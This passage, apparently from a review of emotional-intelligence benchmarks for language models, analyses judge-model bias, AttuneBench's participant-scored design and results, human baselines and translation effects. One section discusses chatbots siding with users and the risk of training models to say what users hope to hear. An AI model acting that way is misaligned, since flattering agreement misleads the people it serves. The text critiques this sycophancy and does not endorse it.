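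Judges can also be consistent without being accurate. Judge models learn from overlapping text, and developers train many of them to produce answers that human raters like. If those raters tended to reward long or flattering answers, five judges could share that preference and agree closely on the wrong scores. Adding more judges would then make the ranking look more certain without making it more accurate. In the council of 20, counting every vote separately gave 90.5% of model pairs clearly different scores, compared with 53.3% for the average judge. Much of that gain would come from having 20 times as many votes, whether or not the votes were right.

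The same objection applies to the agreement between experts and the public on the MSCEIT. Judge models have less basis for judging than either group, because no one has ever comforted them.

Huang, Liu and colleagues also compared their judges' scores with ratings from people who had taken part in real support conversations. The correlation was only about 0.40, or 0.15 on a measure that handles tied ratings better. They attribute the low correlations partly to ratings bunched at the top of a five-point scale, and they acknowledge that their checks don't replace a study in which people use the same rubric. AttuneBench relies on the participants' own judgements instead.

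A more convincing check uses replies whose faults are known in advance. Huang, Liu and colleagues did this with artificial models built to behave in particular ways, and the judges' scores matched 13 of 16 predictions. Benchmark builders could look for a bias that all judges share in the same way, for example by adding 200 words of repetition to a good reply and checking whether the panel scores it higher.

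## Scoring against what the participant felt and wanted

AttuneBench, which came out in May 2026, uses target scoring, meaning that its answer key comes from the users themselves. A judge model, by contrast, has to guess from a transcript what the user felt and what would have helped. Pareto, which built the benchmark with Thoughtful Lab, argues that only the person in a conversation knows what they felt and what kind of reply they wanted. Target scoring suits questions about what someone felt and which reply they liked.

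### One conversation, step by step

Lubrano and colleagues paid eleven adults by the hour to talk to chatbots and annotate the conversations. The following example uses the benchmark's actual steps, but the participant, Dana, and her conversation are invented.

Dana first rates her mood on the PANAS, the list of 20 feelings, this time on a scale from 1 to 7. The software then gives her a random topic from a list of 50. She gets debt, which she can swap for another topic if it distresses her. The software connects her to one of eight chatbots without telling her which, and they talk freely for at least five exchanges. Dana can tag turns where her mood shifts. When she mentions a letter from her bank, she tags that turn "nervous", with an intensity of 5 out of 7.

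Afterwards, Dana rates her mood again and answers questions about the whole conversation, such as whether she mainly wanted to vent or to think through her options, and how well the replies fitted what she needed. Then she goes back through it turn by turn. For each reply, she answers at least ten yes/no questions from a set of 36, answering each one twice, once for what the reply did and once for what she would have liked. One question is whether the reply gave advice before asking anything. Dana answers that it did and that she didn't want it to. The same reply might have suited another participant who wanted advice straight away.

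The chatbot now receives Dana's preferences and writes another reply. Dana also writes her own ideal reply, which may draw on the chatbot's two versions but not copy them. She compares the three in pairs, chooses the one she prefers overall, and answers narrower questions, such as which reply feels less dismissive. She does this for every turn, so one conversation can take her up to 90 minutes. The 200 conversations produced more than 50,000 annotations, but the workload kept the conversations short, and only 38 went beyond six exchanges.

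### How another model predicts her answers

AttuneBench has a model read Dana's conversation one turn at a time, without seeing what comes next, and predict how she annotated it. Dana never talks to the tested model. At each turn, the model first drafts its own reply, which a judge model grades separately. Then it predicts Dana's mood tags, answers the yes/no questions from both points of view, and ranks the three replies without knowing who wrote them. At the end, it predicts her final mood and her answers about the whole conversation.

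The benchmark marks mood tags in two ways. Suppose the tested model chooses "jittery" where Dana chose "nervous". Under exact matching it gets nothing, just as if it had chosen "proud". The other method gives partial credit. It places the 20 feelings on a map by valence (pleasantness) and arousal (intensity), and calculates

credit = 1 − d / D

where d is the distance between the two feelings and D is the distance between the two feelings on the list that are furthest apart. The distances in this table are invented, with D set at 0.8.

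| Model's tag, when Dana tagged "nervous" | Distance | Exact matching | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nervous | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Jittery | 0.1 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Hostile | 0.2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Proud | 0.7 | 0 | 0.13 |

If a turn has several tags, both methods combine the matches into an F1 score, so a model also loses marks for adding feelings that Dana didn't report.

Partial credit is fairer, because few people consistently distinguish feeling nervous from feeling jittery. But the map leaves out dominance, the sense of being in control, and without it anger and fear can end up close together. A model that mistook Dana's nervousness for anger could get most of the credit, even though an angry person needs a very different reply from a frightened one.

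For the rankings, pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model picks the reply the participant preferred, and guessing would get 0.5. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. If Dana ranks her own reply first, the chatbot's new reply second and its original reply last, and a model swaps the top two, it gets two of the three pairs right, for a pairwise accuracy of 0.67 and a tau of 0.33. A tau below zero means the model's ranking is closer to the reverse of the participant's ranking than to the ranking itself.

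The composite score, from 0 to 100, combines three averages. Mood tags count for 24%, and predictions about the whole conversation count for 27%. The remaining 49% is divided equally between pairwise accuracy and the two kinds of yes/no answer.

### Results for eleven models

| Model | Composite | Mood tags, partial credit | What the reply did (%) | What the participant wanted (%) | Pairwise accuracy | Kendall's tau |
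|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.3 | 0.250 | 84.4 | 77.4 | 0.637 | 0.301 |
| GPT-5.5 | 53.7 | 0.261 | 85.4 | 82.1 | 0.538 | 0.024 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 53.6 | 0.255 | 84.3 | 76.7 | 0.646 | 0.338 |
| MiMo v2 Pro | 53.6 | 0.263 | 84.9 | 79.7 | 0.598 | 0.213 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.9 | 0.278 | 85.9 | 81.8 | 0.503 | −0.015 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.8 | 0.276 | 83.2 | 80.2 | 0.560 | 0.124 |
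| Qwen 2.5 72B | 52.2 | 0.257 | 85.9 | 81.7 | 0.450 | −0.127 |
| Mistral Large | 51.8 | 0.227 | 86.2 | 82.7 | 0.517 | 0.029 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3 | 0.251 | 84.1 | 79.1 | 0.512 | −0.030 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.2 | 0.265 | 83.9 | 79.9 | 0.470 | −0.135 |
| Grok 4 | 50.1 | 0.269 | 83.6 | 77.9 | 0.461 | −0.125 |

The composite scores are only 4.2 points apart, but the models' order changes from measure to measure. Opus 4.7 was best at picking the reply a participant preferred and worst at predicting which features the participant wanted in a reply. Mistral Large was best at predicting those features and worst at mood tags. AttuneBench's *Leaderboard* advises readers to read a model's whole row instead of relying on the composite.

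The weights also affect the ranking. The gap in pairwise accuracy between Opus 4.7 and Qwen accounts for 3.2 composite points, while the widest gap in judging what a reply did accounts for 0.5. A model's overall rank therefore depends heavily on how well it ranks replies, and a team that cared more about other skills could reasonably choose weights that produce a different order.

Five models had a negative tau. For Gemini and Sonnet it was so close to zero that their rankings were about as good as guesses, but GPT-5.4, Qwen and Grok tended to rank the replies that participants liked less above the ones they liked more. One explanation is that participants often liked the reply they had written themselves, while many models favour a chatbot's more polished prose. Lubrano and colleagues found that every model except Opus 4.6 favoured its own drafts over the participants' replies. If so, a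 model could do well by identifying the human-written reply, without working out what the participant wanted. A rule that always picks the least chatbot-like reply would be a useful baseline.

On the yes/no questions, every model was better at identifying what a reply did than what the participant wanted, by 3.0 to 7.6 percentage points. The leaderboard lists chance as about 50%, but many of these questions have the same answer for most people, since few want a moral judgement or a reply that keeps repeating emotional language. Someone who knew only what most people want might score well above 50%, so the scores of 77% to 83% probably overstate how well models identify what each participant wanted.

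Models scored lowest on mood tags. Under exact matching, ten of the eleven models scored between 0.133 and 0.141, and Qwen scored 0.106. The differences were not statistically significant. Even with partial credit, no model reached 0.28. Since a wrong guess usually gets some partial credit, scores this low suggest that models often tagged turns that participants had left untagged, or the reverse.

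Models' accuracy about what replies did also fell as conversations went on, from 86.6% in the first third to 83.2% in the last. Ten of the eleven models had their lowest composite scores on conversations about romantic relationships. In a trial on 25 conversations, giving models the participant's starting mood and psychological profile didn't help most of them.

When participants said that replies had fitted them badly, the models had to predict what had felt off. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored almost zero, which looks like a fault in the test, because even a model that understood nothing should sometimes guess right. Perhaps both models predicted that the replies had fitted well and so skipped the question.

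### Participants with a mental health diagnosis

With partial credit, models averaged 0.310 on mood tags from participants without a mental health diagnosis and 0.202 on tags from participants with one. Pareto calls this worrying because misreading users with a diagnosis could do the most harm. Lubrano and colleagues suggest that the PANAS may not suit the way people with mental health conditions express their feelings.

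The comparison is between six people and five. All eleven models showed the gap, but they all read the same conversations, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the gap would appear among other people with a diagnosis. Participants contributed between 2 and 50 conversations each, and the three most active supplied 128 of the 200. If one of those three rarely tagged moods or used the mood words unusually, every model's score for that person's group would fall. The composite scores were slightly higher for participants with a diagnosis (52.8) than for those without (51.9), which is the reverse of the gap. The finding justifies a larger study, but it doesn't yet show that chatbots misread people with anxiety, depression, autism or ADHD more than they misread others.

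### Three people attempt the same predictions

In a pilot, three people read seven of the conversations and predicted the participants' annotations, as the models had. Their pairwise accuracy was 0.500, 0.631 and 0.722, while the eleven models averaged 0.542 on the same conversations. Taking the best model for each conversation gives 0.665, but this overstates the models' accuracy because nobody could have known in advance which one to pick. The three people were right about what the participant wanted 74% to 81% of the time, and the models averaged 80%.

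All three people did better on exact mood tags, at 0.168 to 0.192, than any model did on the full benchmark. They did far worse at identifying what participants had been looking for, with an overlap of 0.07 to 0.19 compared with GPT-5.4's 0.71 on the full benchmark. People are probably better than this at telling whether someone wants to vent or get advice, and Lubrano and colleagues suggest that the three may have ticked too few options.

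By chance, one of the three had been the participant in one of the seven conversations. Predicting their own answers weeks later, this person matched 80.5% of their yes/no preferences but only 60% of their choices between replies. They also gave a different answer about how well the replies had fitted. If people in general reproduce only about 60% of their choices, Opus 4.7's score of 0.646 is as good as a model can be expected to get. One conversation isn't enough to show whether they do, so the reliability of AttuneBench's answer key remains unknown. The team could measure it by asking every participant to annotate a few old conversations again.

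### How much outsiders miss

The case for asking participants what they felt is that outsiders often get it wrong. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 social media users to label 729 of their own posts with any of 27 emotions or "neutral". Other people and language models then labelled the same posts. Against the writers' own labels, readers of the same age group, gender and race as the writer had an F1 score of 0.32, and readers who differed from the writer on at least two of these had 0.28. Language models had 0.40, mainly because they found more of the writers' emotions. All these scores are low, so a benchmark that takes its answer key from outside readers may often mark a model wrong for an answer the writer would have accepted.

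Outside annotators can also be overconfident. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) collected emotion labels for customer-service chats from the participants and from outside annotators. Participants sometimes reported that no label fitted what they felt, but the outside annotators never reported that no label fitted.

How closely people's ratings of their own emotions match observers' ratings may depend on when people rate themselves. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) compared two sets of recordings, using a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. In one set, people rated themselves straight after speaking for about two minutes, and their agreement with observers was −0.04 on arousal and 0.30 on valence. In the other, IEMOCAP, actors rated themselves after watching their own recordings, and agreement was higher, at 0.56 and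 0.78. Acting probably explains some of the difference, but El-Tawil and colleagues attribute it mainly to the timing. People who watch themselves on video are partly observers too. AttuneBench combines the two approaches by having participants tag their moods during the conversation and then revise the tags while rereading it.

El-Tawil and colleagues also found that models predicted valence much better when people talked about things that mattered to them. AttuneBench assigns topics at random, so some of its low scores may come from conversations participants didn't care much about.

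### Other benchmarks that use people's own reports

Few studies closely resemble AttuneBench. One that does, *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025), had ten times as many participants, 109 employees of a large technology company. Over about four weeks, they held 695 conversations with chatbots about real tasks and problems. They rated the empathy of each reply on seven dimensions, such as whether the chatbot understood their feelings and whether it remembered what they had said. Participants considered empathy relevant to only 46% of the replies. A single poor reply lowered the rating of the whole conversation by about two-thirds of a point on a five-point scale, so averaging the ratings of all the replies could hide the one that spoiled the conversation.

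Suh and colleagues then had GPT-4o read 672 of the conversations and predict how empathetic the participants had found them. It chose the correct level out of five 48.7% of the time. But 314 of the conversations were at the highest level, so always predicting that level would have been right 46.7% of the time. The rank correlation between its predictions and the participants' ratings was 0.37, so it did detect some differences.

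*Fluent but Unfeeling* (Shu, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) describes EXPRESS, which gets self-reports without recruiting anyone by using 33,679 Reddit posts in which people named their own feelings. The researchers hid the emotion words and asked models to restore them. GPT-4o found the exact word 31% of the time and a word with the same mix of basic emotions 39% of the time, so "furious" could count for "angry". RoBERTa, a far smaller model from 2019 built to fill in missing words, scored 32% and 37%. The task therefore seems to reward knowing which words people usually write at least as much as working out how they feel.

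Three emotion experts, who didn't know which word was whose, looked at 213 posts for which GPT-4o and the author had chosen clearly different words. By majority vote, they preferred the model's word for 97 posts and the author's for 89. The authors may still have been right about their own feelings, because they knew things that they hadn't put in the post. But readers often can't tell from the text which word is right, and a model shouldn't lose marks for failing to find information that isn't there. AttuneBench has the same problem whenever a participant feels something and gives no sign of it.

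### What participants can't tell a benchmark

People are the best authority on what they felt and wanted, but a much weaker one on what would have been good for them. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice, answering each post in its default style, as a close friend and as a therapist. As a friend, it agreed more with the writer's account of what had happened and who was to blame, while as a therapist it agreed less and more often suggested another view of the situation. Members of the public rated the three styles as similarly helpful, and noticed only 60% of the cases of agreement that two clinically trained raters had both identified.

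These raters hadn't written the posts themselves, but someone who is furious with a sister is probably no better than an onlooker at noticing that a chatbot has simply taken their side. If that person wants to hear that the sister is to blame, a model scores higher on AttuneBench for predicting it. A model needs to predict what users hope to hear, even when there is good reason to tell them something else. But a developer who trained a model to produce the preferred replies would be teaching it to say what users hope to hear as well as predict it.

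The scores also depend on the participants' honesty. Lubrano and colleagues asked them to talk about real experiences, but learned that some had described past events as if they were happening now. A person who retells an old break-up may report remembered feelings rather than current ones. People may also hold back on painful subjects, which could be one reason romantic relationships were so difficult for the models.

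The biggest limitation is that there were only eleven participants. An Opus model had the highest pairwise accuracy for seven of them, so that result doesn't depend on one or two people. But all eleven were native English speakers living in the United States, and the team chose them partly for their willingness to discuss sensitive topics. They were also reacting mostly to old chatbots, since GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, was used in 119 of the 200 conversations. People who find it rude to complain, or who expect firm advice from anyone they confide in, might want different replies. Lubrano and colleagues plan to recruit more participants and limit how many conversations each can contribute.

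## Comparing models with people

A claim that a model is above or below human level needs a human baseline, the score that a specified group of people gets on the same items. The choice of group matters because a model that outscores first-year students may still fall short of experienced nurses. The group must also be large enough, and AttuneBench's pilot had too few people, with only three. The people and the model must be tested under the same conditions. If the people say what they would really do while the model tries to give the best answer, their scores don't measure the same thing.

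Few benchmarks meet all these requirements, and two of the best-known comparisons contradict each other. In 2024, Sabour and colleagues reported that people did better than every model on EmoBench. A year later, Schlegel and colleagues reported that six models did better than people on five ability tests.

### Six models take five human tests

Schlegel and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and January 2025. Each model took each test ten times, always in a new conversation. The human scores are averages from the tests' original validation studies. The table gives scores as percentages of the available points, and its last column gives the score expected from random guessing.

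| Test | Models | People | Who the people were | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM (what to do) | 78 | 52 | 112 Australian undergraduates | 25 |
| STEU (what people feel) | 78 | 60 | 200 Australian undergraduates | 20 |
| GEMOK-Blends (pairs of emotions) | 85 | 67 | 180 online workers | 20 |
| GECo, regulation | 86 | 56 | 149 students and university staff | 50 |
| GECo, management | 75 | 45 | The same 149 | 20 |

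The models averaged 81% and the people 56%. The weakest model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, averaged 76%, and every model beat the human average on every test. The result is too consistent to be luck, but there are several reasons to doubt the size of the gap.

Another group of people did better than the original groups. For the second half of the study, the team recruited 467 native English speakers in the United States and the United Kingdom, mostly in their thirties and forties, and each took one of the original tests. They averaged 62%. Much of the increase came from the STEM, on which they scored 69%, but they took a short form of it. On the three tests that the team didn't shorten, the new group averaged 59%, the original groups 56% and the models 82%, so the models' lead shrinks only from 26 percentage points to 23.

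The students' STEM scores, which averaged 52%, also varied oddly little. Their standard deviation was only 7 points, about what luck alone would produce on 44 questions marked right or wrong. The original study may have scored the answers differently, for example with partial credit, in which case 52% and 78% aren't comparable.

The instructions may matter more. The models' largest leads, 30 points each, are on the two GECo subtests, which ask people what they would think or do at work. Someone who honestly answers that he would blame an unfair boss loses points. On the regulation subtest, choosing two of the four thoughts at random earns half the points on average, and people scored only six points higher. University students and staff surely know that blaming oneself is less helpful than making a plan, so many of them were probably reporting their habits. Schlegel and colleagues describe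 the models' task as choosing the correct option, and a model has no workplace habits to report. The comparison may therefore be between people's typical performance and the models' best.

The team sees this steadiness as an advantage of AI, because mood, tiredness and competing demands often keep people from using what they know. That is reasonable when comparing who gives better advice on paper, but a chatbot won't necessarily act on the same knowledge in a conversation, as GPT-5's results on FACET showed.

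A model can score above the average person without scoring above nearly everyone. On the GEMOK-Blends, the models' average was one standard deviation of people's scores (18 points) above the human average. If people's scores followed a bell curve, about one person in six did at least as well as the average model on that test, and about one in twelve did on the STEU.

The study's significance tests overstate the certainty of the lead because they count all 60 runs as separate test-takers, when ten runs of one model are more like one person taking a test ten times. The six models also gave very similar results across the items, with an agreement of 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Items that people found easy tended to be easy for the models too, but the correlation was only 0.46.

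### ChatGPT-4 writes its own versions

Schlegel and colleagues then asked ChatGPT-4 to write a new version of each test. They first told it the right answers to the items it had missed, and adjusted their prompts until the new items had the required form. ChatGPT-4 wrote the scenarios and options and decided which answers were correct.

The model might have just reworded the original scenarios, so the team had 434 other people compare the new ones with the originals. Only 13 of the 105 new scenarios scored at least 5 out of 7 for similarity to any original. In one of these pairs, Laura is nervous about a presentation to the company board, and Darla about presenting her work to a group of senior people.

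The 467 participants were split across five studies, one for each test, with 90 to 97 people in each. Everyone took the original and the new version in random order, without being told that an AI had written one of them, and then took a vocabulary test and a second test of emotional intelligence. The team counted two versions as equivalent on a property only if the difference was reliably smaller than a limit set in advance, usually 0.2 standard deviations. Failing this requirement means that the data can't rule out a difference that matters, not that the versions differ.

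| Property | Originals | ChatGPT-4's versions | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty (% correct) | 62 | 63 | Equivalent |
| Clarity, rated 0–100 | 81.0 | 82.1 | Not shown to be equivalent |
| Realism, rated 0–100 | 79.6 | 80.8 | New versions slightly higher |
| Variety (piles people sorted the scenarios into) | 6.9 | 6.4 | Originals more varied |
| Average correlation of an item with the total score | 0.18 | 0.26 | Not shown to be equivalent |
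| Correlation with vocabulary | 0.24 | 0.14 | Not shown to be equivalent |
| Correlation with another EI test | 0.32 | 0.24 | Not shown to be equivalent |

Clarity probably should have passed the equivalence test. The team estimated that the new versions were between 0.17 standard deviations clearer and 0.01 less clear than the originals, which is within the limit. The published test statistic instead fits a limit of 0.2 points on the 100-point scale, which hardly any two tests could meet.

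The one property that did pass is less impressive than it looks, because the average hides large differences between tests.

| Test | Original (% correct) | ChatGPT-4's version (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| STEM, short form | 69 | 93 |
| STEU, short form | 63 | 62 |
| GEMOK-Blends | 68 | 47 |
| GECo, regulation | 54 | 65 |
| GECo, management | 54 | 49 |

The new STEM was much easier than the original and the new GEMOK-Blends much harder, and the two differences roughly cancelled out. Only the STEU kept its difficulty, but the items in the new version were barely correlated with one another, with an internal consistency of 0.11 compared with 0.41 for the original. *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, a summary for general readers, says the new tests were "equally clear and realistic" and had similar reliability and validity. The claim about clarity and realism is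 close to the truth, but the paper's evidence on reliability and validity is inconclusive.

People's scores on the old and new versions correlated at 0.46 on average, so the versions measure something in common. Schlegel and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT-4 can draft a first set of items but can't replace the trials that test-makers use to find and remove bad ones. That conclusion is reasonable, and it would be unfair to expect more of ChatGPT-4, since human test-makers also discard many of their drafts.

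The low human score on the new GEMOK-Blends also needs careful interpretation. People agreed with ChatGPT-4's answer key less than half the time. They may have misunderstood the characters, or ChatGPT-4 may have chosen the wrong answers or written several options that fit equally well. If ChatGPT-4 took this test and scored 90%, its performance could look superhuman, although the model would only have agreed with its own answer key.

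### The people who beat GPT-4 on EmoBench

Sabour and colleagues recruited their human participants through online surveys. They chose 48 of the 70 people who registered and put 12 in each of four groups, one for each combination of language (English or Chinese) and task (understanding or dilemmas). They excluded anyone under 21, to ensure what they called emotional maturity, and anyone who didn't answer six sample questions correctly. Each group answered 30 questions from the benchmark, and the paper compares their scores with the models' scores on the same questions. People did better than the models on both tasks. GPT-4 came close to the human average, especially on the dilemmas, but not to the highest human scores.

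The entry test raised the human baseline. Someone who gets 80% of such questions right has a 26% chance of getting six right in a row (0.8⁶ = 0.26). GPT-4, which got 60% of the English understanding questions right, would have a 5% chance, so it probably would not have qualified as a participant. The baseline describes people with an average age of 23 who had already done well on EmoBench questions, although the paper's abstract compares models with "the average human".

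Screening doesn't explain the whole result, though. If all 70 people took the entry test, at least 48 got every question right, so the group would have averaged at least 69% even if the other 22 got every question wrong. That is above GPT-4's 60% on understanding, so people would have led there without screening, provided the sample questions were about as hard as the rest. But it is below GPT-4's 75.5% on the dilemmas, so screening alone could explain the human lead there.

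People also got more preparation. Their guide to the understanding task listed the emotions, explained how they combine and included a sample question, while the models got a short instruction to consider the scenario from the person's point of view. The sample of 30 questions is also small. If a model gets 60% of them right, the margin of error is about 18 points either way, so a different selection of similar questions could have reversed a narrow result.

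### EmoBench-M's missing human score

Hu and colleagues write that EmoBench-M reveals a "substantial performance gap" between models and people, and that models are "markedly inferior to human benchmarks" at all three of its levels. But their score tables and appendix give no human scores. The summary table has a row for random guessing but none for people.

The three graduate students who checked the clips couldn't provide a fair baseline, because the benchmark kept a clip only if their most common label matched the original. Their majority vote would therefore score 100% on every single-label task. Their individual scores could average anywhere from 67%, if one of the three always disagreed, to 100%. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 72.1% on acted speech, which could be slightly better than the average student or far worse.

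People may well beat the models on many of these tasks. To find out, the team would have to show a few hundred of the remaining clips to new viewers who haven't seen the labels, and give them the same prompts and options. A few dozen viewers would be enough for a first estimate, and the test would cost little compared with running 27 models on the whole benchmark.

### How opposite headlines arise

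Models improved, but that can't fully explain why the 2024 and 2025 results differ. ChatGPT-4 averaged 79% in the study by Schlegel and colleagues, 17 points above the higher of the two human averages, while models of roughly the same generation scored below people on EmoBench. The two teams may not have tested the same system, because OpenAI may have changed the model behind the ChatGPT-4 name after the EmoBench tests.

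How test-makers choose items explains much of this. Psychologists write ability tests to distinguish between people, so they have little use for questions that everyone gets right, and human averages end up near the middle of the scale. Sabour and colleagues instead wrote scenarios to expose models' mistakes, and edited dilemmas so that people would agree on the answer.

Two reasonable tests of emotional intelligence can rank people and a model differently just because they use different mixes of questions. Suppose people get 90% of trick scenarios right and a model gets 50%, while on questions based on psychological theory, people get 50% right and the model gets 80%. On a test with 30 trick scenarios and 10 theory questions, people would score 80% and the model 57.5%. On a test with 10 trick scenarios and 30 theory questions, people would score 60% and the model 72.5%.

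The choice of participants also contributed to the difference in results. The test-makers' samples included students and online workers who weren't selected for their ability to answer the questions, while EmoBench's participants had to qualify. If Schlegel and colleagues had admitted only people who got six STEU questions right in a row, their human average would have been much higher.

Both headlines are also out of date. The finding that people beat GPT-4 is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, and the six models in the later study are about two years old. GPT-4 had already beaten the average student on SECEU in 2023. A careful report of these results would name the model, its date, the test and the people, because the evidence doesn't support a claim as broad as "AI beats humans at emotional intelligence". It could say, for example, that "ChatGPT-4 scored higher in December 2024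 than a group of Australian undergraduates had on the STEU".

### Whose answers a translated test rewards

A human standard can also depend on language. In FACET, GPT-5 recognised 57.6% of hidden emotions in Chinese but only 31.9% in English, though the items were meant to be the same. All nine models scored 11 to 26 points higher in Chinese on this task. The table shows the nine models' average published score on each task that has an answer key.

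| Task | How the model answers | Chinese | English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden emotions | From a list of 62 emotions | 47.4 | 29.2 | 18 |
| Apparent emotions | From the same list | 60.3 | 51.4 | 9 |
| Emotion prediction | From the same list | 48.5 | 43.1 | 5 |
| Crisis recognition | One of five levels of risk | 56.5 | 54.2 | 2 |
| Social adequacy | One of several written options | 63.9 | 64.1 | 0 |

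Lv and colleagues favour a cultural explanation. They use Chinese to represent what the anthropologist Edward Hall called high-context communication, in which people leave much of the meaning unsaid, and English to represent low-context communication, in which people put it into words. On this view, the model has to switch between two sets of social conventions, and its performance suffers most on hidden emotions and empathy because they depend on those conventions.

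They also argue that most models' understanding of emotions is anchored in English training data. The scores don't support that, since all nine models averaged higher in Chinese on the tasks with answer keys. The argument relies on standardised scores, which compare each model with the other eight in the same language and so remove any overall difference in scores between the languages. Kimi K2 counts as leaning towards English by this method, although it got more answers right in Chinese.

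Greater familiarity with Chinese does not explain the gap either. On hidden emotions, the four American models scored about 20 points higher in Chinese on average, and the five Chinese models about 17 points higher. If training on Chinese text were the main cause, the Chinese models should have shown the larger difference.

The list of emotions seems to be part of the problem, since the three tasks that use it have the three largest differences in the table and the other two have almost none. Lv and colleagues say they filtered the list for relevance to emotional expression in Chinese, though elsewhere they say they refined it to suit both languages. Because close answers score nothing, a slight shift in a word's meaning can make a right answer wrong. "Grievance", which models often chose by mistake, more often means a complaint than a feeling in English, but here it is probably a translation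 of the Chinese *weiqu*, the hurt of being wronged and having to put up with it.

The team checked the translation by translating the items back and comparing them with the originals. This reveals plain errors, but not a label that is a standard dictionary equivalent and still the wrong word for an English speaker to use. If translators turn *weiqu* into "grievance" and then "grievance" back into *weiqu*, the result matches the original.

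The list of labels can't be the only cause, because both tasks use the same labels and the difference is twice as large for hidden emotions as for apparent ones. Indirect speech seems to matter too. A polite question that sounds resentful in Chinese may sound merely polite in English, even when translated faithfully, and then the English item no longer contains the clue. This makes the effects of culture and translation hard to separate.

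EmoBench is useful for comparing languages because some of its questions were written in Chinese and others in English, and each was translated into the other language. It shows no general advantage for Chinese. GPT-4 did about six points better in English on the understanding questions and two points better on the dilemmas. But on the questions about emotional cues, ten of the twelve models did better in Chinese, including GPT-4, which scored 75.9% in Chinese and 70.5% in English. There are only 28 of these questions, so a five-point gap amounts to one or two questions, and the result is only a hint that models read subtle cues slightly better in Chinese.

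Two experiments could separate the explanations. In one, models would read the English conversations but choose from the Chinese list of emotions, and then the reverse. If their scores rose with the Chinese list, the labels would be the cause. In the other, English and Chinese speakers would answer the items in their own languages. FACET's main results compare models only with one another, so they don't show whether English speakers would agree with the answer key. If English speakers chose the same "wrong" answers as GPT-5, its score of 31.9% would measure how closely its answers match a Chinese reading of the conversations, and raising that score could make it worse at understanding English speakers.

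The five tests that Schlegel and colleagues used come from Australia and Switzerland, their new participants lived in the United States and the United Kingdom, and the models learned largely from Western text. The team warns that an answer counted as correct in this setting may be inappropriate elsewhere. For example, the best reply to an angry superior depends on how openly people in that workplace may disagree with their superiors. The models' 81% score therefore measures agreement with Western theories and experts, and it may not carry over to users in Lagos or Jakarta.

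EmoBench and FACET cover only English and Chinese, so their results don't show how models would do in Arabic, Hindi or Swahili. Translating the same items would be the easiest way to extend the benchmarks, but the translations would keep the original writers' assumptions. In a fairer test, local writers would produce some of the scenarios, local people would decide the correct answers, and each language would have its own human baseline. Scores would be harder to compare across languages, but each would show how well a model understands speakers of that language.

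## Checking whether the scores measure emotional intelligence

A chatbot can outscore a group of undergraduates on a test of emotional intelligence for reasons that have little to do with emotion, such as having seen the questions before. Psychologists have similar worries about testing people, and American professional bodies publish standards for the evidence a test needs. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) applies those standards to research on language models. Under these standards, validity belongs to a particular interpretation of the scores, not to the test itself. So evidence that a test measures emotional intelligence in people doesn't show that it does so in a model.

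The standards distinguish five kinds of evidence.

| Kind of evidence | What it should show | A check that benchmark builders could run |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The items cover the ability and little else | Compare the items with a definition written beforehand |
| Response process | Test-takers use the ability to reach their answers | Change one fact in a story and see whether the answer changes as it should |
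| Internal structure | Scores on the parts go together as the theory predicts | Correlate the tasks with one another across many models |
| Relations to other measures | Scores follow tests of the same ability more closely than tests of other things | Give the same models other emotional tests and a test of general knowledge |
| Consequences | Acting on the scores has the intended effects | Study people who use the models that scored well |

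None of the benchmarks described so far has evidence of all five kinds.

### What the items cover and what they let in

The most obvious weakness in content is that the benchmarks leave out whole branches of emotional intelligence, above all the use of emotions to aid thought. Coverage can also be narrow within a branch. Paech had GPT-4 write the dialogues for the original EQ-Bench, and found that they lacked nuance and ended predictably unless he asked for conflict or tension. Every scene is therefore tense, so a high score is little evidence of how well a model would recognise boredom or quiet contentment.

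Scores can also depend on skills that have nothing to do with emotion. In SECEU, the test in which a model divides ten points among four emotions, small models may lose marks because they are bad at arithmetic. Paech points out that a language model also writes its numbers one after another, so if it gives five points to the first emotion and four to the second, it has one point left for the other two, even if the last emotion is the strongest. In EQ-Bench, he dropped the rule that points must add up to ten. He also left unreadable answers out of the average, so that tidy formatting wouldn't raise a model's score, and failed any model with fewer than 50 readable answers out of 60.

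The answer key also limits what the test can measure. In one EQ-Bench dialogue, Cecilia tells Brandon, a critic, that he dissects art "like a cold, lifeless body on an autopsy table". The reference answer gives Brandon 5 points for dismissive, 4 for confident, 1 for offended and none for empathetic. A model that rates him as quite offended loses marks, although some critics would be offended. Paech chose the reference answers himself because he thought SECEU's method of averaging a crowd's answers had kept it from measuring much above the human average. He acknowledges that EQ-Bench can't measure more insight than its authors have.

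### How models reach their answers

A test measures emotional understanding only if the test-taker works out what happened, what it meant to the person and how the person would feel. A model that has memorized the answer doesn't need to do this. The STEU and STEM items have been available to researchers since 2008, and anyone can download the EmoBench and EQ-Bench questions. AttuneBench's conversations and annotations are also public. Lubrano and colleagues ask developers not to train on them, but admit that nothing enforces the request.

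Rewording a test's items is a partial check on whether models have memorised them. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models three questionnaires written for people, on sexism, racism and morality. They had GPT-5 reword every item, corrected the results by hand, and counted how many of each model's answers stayed the same. They also gave both versions to 150 people in the United States. Most models were about as consistent as the people, which suggests that these models' answers didn't just depend on having seen the original wording before.

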